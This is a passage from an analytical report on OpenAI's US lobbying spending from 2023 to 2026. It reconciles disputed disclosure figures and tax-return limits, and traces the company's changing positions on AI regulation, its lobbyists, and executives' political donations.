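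A rough calculation supports this. A Legis1 article on OpenAI's lobbying up to September 2025 gives totals of $600,000 for DLA Piper and $590,000 for Akin Gump. If those totals start with each firm's first day, DLA Piper earned an average of $75,000 a quarter and Akin Gump about $79,000. At those rates, DLA Piper would have earned $75,000 in the last quarter of 2023 and Akin Gump about $35,000 for its 41 days, or $110,000 altogether. Fees usually vary from quarter to quarter, so an actual total of $120,000 would be unsurprising.

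If this explanation is correct, the right total is $260,000 and $380,000 is too high, unless OpenAI wrongly left the firms' fees out of its own report. Other companies have made that mistake, but nothing published about the 2023 filing suggests that OpenAI did.

### The $293,166 figure

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that controlled the company in 2023, reported no lobbying spending in its tax records for 2020 through 2023. In *Request for OpenAI Inc. lobbying activities*, Wiggers (2024) asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for documents on what he took to be the nonprofit's lobbying expenditures: $799,527 in 2020, $213,956 in 2021, $204,415 in 2022 and $293,166 in 2023. These amounts are the most the nonprofit could have spent on lobbying each year without owing a tax on that spending.

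US charities may lobby but can lose their tax exemption if they do too much of it. Under section 501(h) of the tax code, a charity can choose to have its lobbying measured against a dollar limit based on how much it spends on its charitable purposes. It calculates the limit on the schedule *Political Campaign and Lobbying Activities*, which it attaches to its annual IRS return. For a charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million, the limit is $225,000 plus 5 percent of the amount above $1.5 million.

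OpenAI, Inc. entered $2,863,325 for 2023, so the calculation is:

$225,000 + 5% × ($2,863,325 − $1,500,000) = $225,000 + $68,166 = $293,166

The same calculation gives the figure for 2022. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 shows total expenses of $1,294,149 for the previous year. A charity of that size has a limit of $175,000 plus 10 percent of the amount above $1 million, which comes to $204,415, the amount in the request. The annual figures rose and fell with the nonprofit's general spending and contain no information about its lobbying.

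Wiggers later appealed, citing $2,863,325 as the nonprofit's lobbying expenditures over the four years. That figure was its spending on all charitable purposes in 2023 alone. The IRS rejected the request.

On its tax return, OpenAI, Inc. answered "Yes" to the question of whether it engaged in lobbying or had a section 501(h) election in effect. That answer could mislead a reader, because a charity that has made the election has to answer "Yes" even if it spent nothing on lobbying.

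The nonprofit's report of zero lobbying spending is also consistent with the $260,000. OpenAI, Inc. had two employees in 2023 and reported no spending on salaries. Park worked for the operating company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which was also the client of DLA Piper and Akin Gump.

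## 2024 to 2026: higher spending and changing positions on regulation

OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose in 2024 and again in 2025. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on the US government, puts the total for 2023 to 2025 at $5.01 million. OpenAI spent $260,000 of that in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, which leaves $2.99 million for 2025. It spent another $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024.

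| Quarter | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | None | $340,000 | $560,000 | $1,020,000 |
| April to June | None | $460,000 | $620,000 | $1,200,000 |
| July to September | None | $450,000 | $920,000 | Combined figure only (see below) |
| October to December | $260,000 | $510,000 | $890,000 | Report due January 2027 |
| Total | $260,000 | $1,760,000 | $2,990,000 | $2,220,000 (first half) |

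OpenAI's own report confirms the $890,000 for the last quarter of 2025. Most of the other amounts come from journalists and watchdog groups, and the remaining three were calculated by subtraction. The amounts for the second and third quarters of 2024 rely on TechCrunch's figure of $800,000 for the first half of that year and MIT Technology Review's figure of $510,000 for its last quarter. The $620,000 is the 2025 total minus the other three quarters.

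*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for April to June, but the amounts for that quarter in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) total only $4.42 million. POGO may have counted outside firms' fees twice by adding them to the companies' own totals. Either way, its figure can't be used to estimate OpenAI's share, though the upward trend is probably real.

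The same mistake almost certainly explains Legis1's figure of $5.33 million for OpenAI's spending by September 2025. The quarterly amounts to that point total $4.12 million, and adding the income of DLA Piper ($600,000), Akin Gump ($590,000) and Hogan Lovells ($20,000) gives exactly $5.33 million.

### Did spending rise sevenfold?

In January 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had increased its lobbying spending nearly sevenfold in a year. The $1.76 million OpenAI spent in 2024 is 6.8 times the $260,000 for 2023, but the 2023 figure covers only the last quarter. OpenAI spent an average of $440,000 a quarter in 2024, about 1.7 times what it spent in the last quarter of 2023. In the last quarter of 2024 it spent $510,000, roughly double the amount a year earlier.

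Spending grew by another 70 percent in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, quarterly spending was 4.6 times the 2023 figure, still short of a sevenfold increase, which would require $1.82 million a quarter.

### OpenAI and other companies

OpenAI was one of many newcomers to AI lobbying in 2023. CNBC reported in February 2024 that OpenSecrets had counted more than 450 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022. The number grew by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2024, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. In 2025, more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once, according to *Generative Influence* by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

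The table below compares OpenAI with four other companies. The 2025 amounts for the three largest come from DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and most of the 2026 amounts come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). TechCrunch reported Anthropic's total for 2023.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 (one quarter) | $2.99 million | $1.20 million |
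| Anthropic | $280,000 | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| Microsoft | $9 million | $9.36 million | $2.69 million |
| Google | $12 million | $13.10 million (Alphabet) | $3.57 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $26.29 million | $5.99 million |

Microsoft outspent OpenAI about eight to one in the last quarter of 2023 and a little over two to one in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's spending hardly changed, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because OpenAI spent more. Anthropic's spending grew even faster. It rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, during a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

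These totals cover lobbying on all issues, not only AI. The big companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and online safety, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Amazon's subjects in one quarter of 2025 included satellite communications, music licensing and telehealth (Axios, 2025). Filers don't divide their spending by issue, so nobody outside Meta can say how much of its $26 million went to AI. Almost everything OpenAI lobbies on concerns AI, so its spending on AI may be closer to the large companies' than the table suggests.

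Lobbying totals also depend on which subsidiaries a source counts. For the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported $4.13 million for Google's parent company Alphabet and its subsidiaries, while Axios reported $2.9 million for Google.

### New lobbyists and new issues

The first lobbying firm OpenAI added after 2023 was Hogan Lovells, whose registration took effect on January 11, 2024. The law firm named one lobbyist, Norm Coleman, a US senator from 2003 to 2009, and described the work as "Artificial intelligence research and deployment". Coleman signed the registration form on March 8, 57 days after the effective date. That missed the 45-day deadline, unless the form replaced an earlier one.

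Miller Strategies started working for OpenAI on November 11, 2024, six days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Its founder, Jeffrey Miller, disclosed no government posts. The other lobbyist, Jonathan Hiler, had been director of legislative affairs for Vice President Mike Pence and legislative director for Senator Tom Cotton, both Republicans. Miller Strategies also selected the energy code, ENG, which neither Akin Gump nor Hogan Lovells had done. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted better access to the incoming administration, though the form gives no reason for the hire.

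By the end of 2025 Miller Strategies had earned $680,000 from OpenAI, more than any of its other outside firms, according to the Revolving Door Project. Akin Gump had earned $640,000 and DLA Piper $590,000. Mercury Public Affairs, which OpenAI hired later, had earned $120,000, and Hogan Lovells $20,000. Together these fees equal about 41 percent of OpenAI's reported spending for 2023 to 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 the share was about a third, so OpenAI's own staff and their costs accounted for more of the total.

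OpenAI had four in-house lobbyists in the second half of 2025. Chan Park now worked with Matt Rimkunas, a former deputy chief of staff to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham; Justin Oswald, a former chief of staff to the Democratic representative Grace Meng; and Meghan Dorn, who had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In April 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* reported that the company had recruited lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, partly because of fights over data centers and their energy use.

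That concern also appears in the disclosures. OpenAI's reports now list "cloud computing and infrastructure", and Akin Gump has added data centers and workforce development to its original description. Copyright and cybersecurity remain on the list. The bills named include the NO FAKES Act of 2024, which deals with unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

### Public support for regulation and private requests

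In April 2024, TIME reported that AI companies that called for regulation in public often asked for permissive or voluntary rules in private meetings, according to congressional staff and others familiar with those meetings. The industry's disclosures could neither confirm nor refute this. The claim was about AI companies in general, and TIME did not tie a particular private request to OpenAI, so the report is only indirect evidence about OpenAI.

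The European records that TIME obtained in 2023 are better evidence because they name OpenAI and show what it asked for, but they concern a different law.

The lobbying disclosures show that OpenAI spent $1.02 million in early 2026 and list the subjects it lobbied on, but the Revolving Door Project's claim that the money was spent "to stymie regulation" is the group's own inference. OpenAI's public statements about particular laws are more useful evidence of its position.

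OpenAI was still neutral on every bill in January 2024, but in July it endorsed three in the Senate. One was the CREATE AI Act, which DLA Piper had already listed in its filings. Another, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given a permanent legal basis to the federal AI Safety Institute, which tested models and developed voluntary standards. The third would have funded AI education. The bills supported research, training and voluntary standards, but none included the licensing requirement for developers that Altman had proposed in 2023.

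### California's SB 1047

OpenAI soon faced a stricter bill in California. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and later to hire independent auditors. Like Altman's 2023 proposals, it included outside audits and a threshold that spared smaller developers, but it had no licensing system.

OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set rules for the most serious risks. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize any specific provision. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for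 regulation but opposed it now that legislators were considering an actual bill. OpenAI said they had mischaracterized its position. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Kwon's argument has some merit, since Altman had asked Congress, not the states, to create an agency, and developers would find one national standard easier to follow than fifty state ones. But it would be more persuasive if OpenAI had backed a federal bill with comparable duties. The three federal bills it endorsed that summer contained no such duties.

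The federal totals leave out OpenAI's spending on state lobbying. OpenAI paid the firm DeVeau Burr $107,750 in 2024 to lobby in California on SB 1047 and other AI bills, and $151,250 in 2025. In Texas, where lobbyists disclose their pay in ranges, OpenAI spent between about $0.9 million and $1.7 million over 2025 and 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project.

### Federal preemption and copyright in 2025

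After Trump took office, OpenAI asked for federal preemption, meaning federal law that would override state AI laws. The Revolving Door Project's profile of Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, cites a March 2025 report that he had discussed a list of priorities at the White House. The list included preemption, "balanced" export controls, investment in infrastructure, government use of AI and permission for AI to use copyrighted material. In its formal proposals that month, OpenAI suggested giving developers relief from state rules in return for working voluntarily with the federal government.

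OpenAI's position on copyright changed less than any of its others. It wanted the government to protect AI training as fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, arguing that this was necessary to stay ahead of China. The China argument was new, but Altman had taken a similar position in 2023, when he told Senator Tillis that he opposed limits on who may learn from a work.

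The clearest change in position came on May 8, 2025, when Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. He was objecting to prior approval itself, which includes the kind of licensing he proposed in 2023, even though that plan covered only future models above a high threshold.

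Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws. OpenAI and much of the industry had asked for federal preemption, so OpenAI's own influence on the order is hard to measure.

Meanwhile, OpenAI became more accepting of state laws that required transparency. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. OpenAI did not endorse it, but a spokesperson said the company was "happy with the outcome". New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and OpenAI publicly claimed credit for its close resemblance to California's. OpenAI then supported a third such law, Illinois' SB 315, which goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. By 2026, OpenAI was therefore again supporting independent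 audits, one of the ideas Altman had put to Senator Kennedy.

### From voluntary testing to a slowdown

OpenAI still preferred voluntary arrangements at the federal level in the first half of 2026. It worked with the White House on an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. The order lets companies give the government up to 30 days to examine a model for cybersecurity risks before release. This review somewhat resembles the tests Altman described in 2023, except that companies can decline to take part.

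In September 2026 a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention to the risk of human extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Altman supported the call. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI pledged to slow development and paused training of its most capable models. On September 29 leading AI executives signed an accord on model safety with Trump.

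Altman's support for a slowdown was a change from 2023, when he rejected an open letter's call for a six-month pause. The pledge also differed from licensing because it was voluntary and OpenAI could reverse it without asking an agency. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

Competitors that agree to a coordinated slowdown may also violate antitrust law. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" recalls the criticism of Altman's licensing plan, that leading companies were using safety to protect themselves from competitors. AI labs were also lobbying on antitrust by the third quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

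### Executives' political donations

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, donated $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That is about five times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025. The Brockmans are also among the largest funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC that promotes the AI industry's interests.

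Altman gave $1 million to Trump's second inaugural fund. Tools for Humanity, a separate startup he co-founded and chairs, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million. Neither these gifts nor the Brockmans' are OpenAI lobbying expenses, and they do not show what the company asked of any official. Lawmakers who know who runs OpenAI may still associate the gifts with the company.

Some published totals combine company and personal donations. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterms, from AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic and from individuals including Altman, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI itself also founded and funded a political committee for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. The federal lobbying figures also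 exclude this spending because it went to a state campaign.
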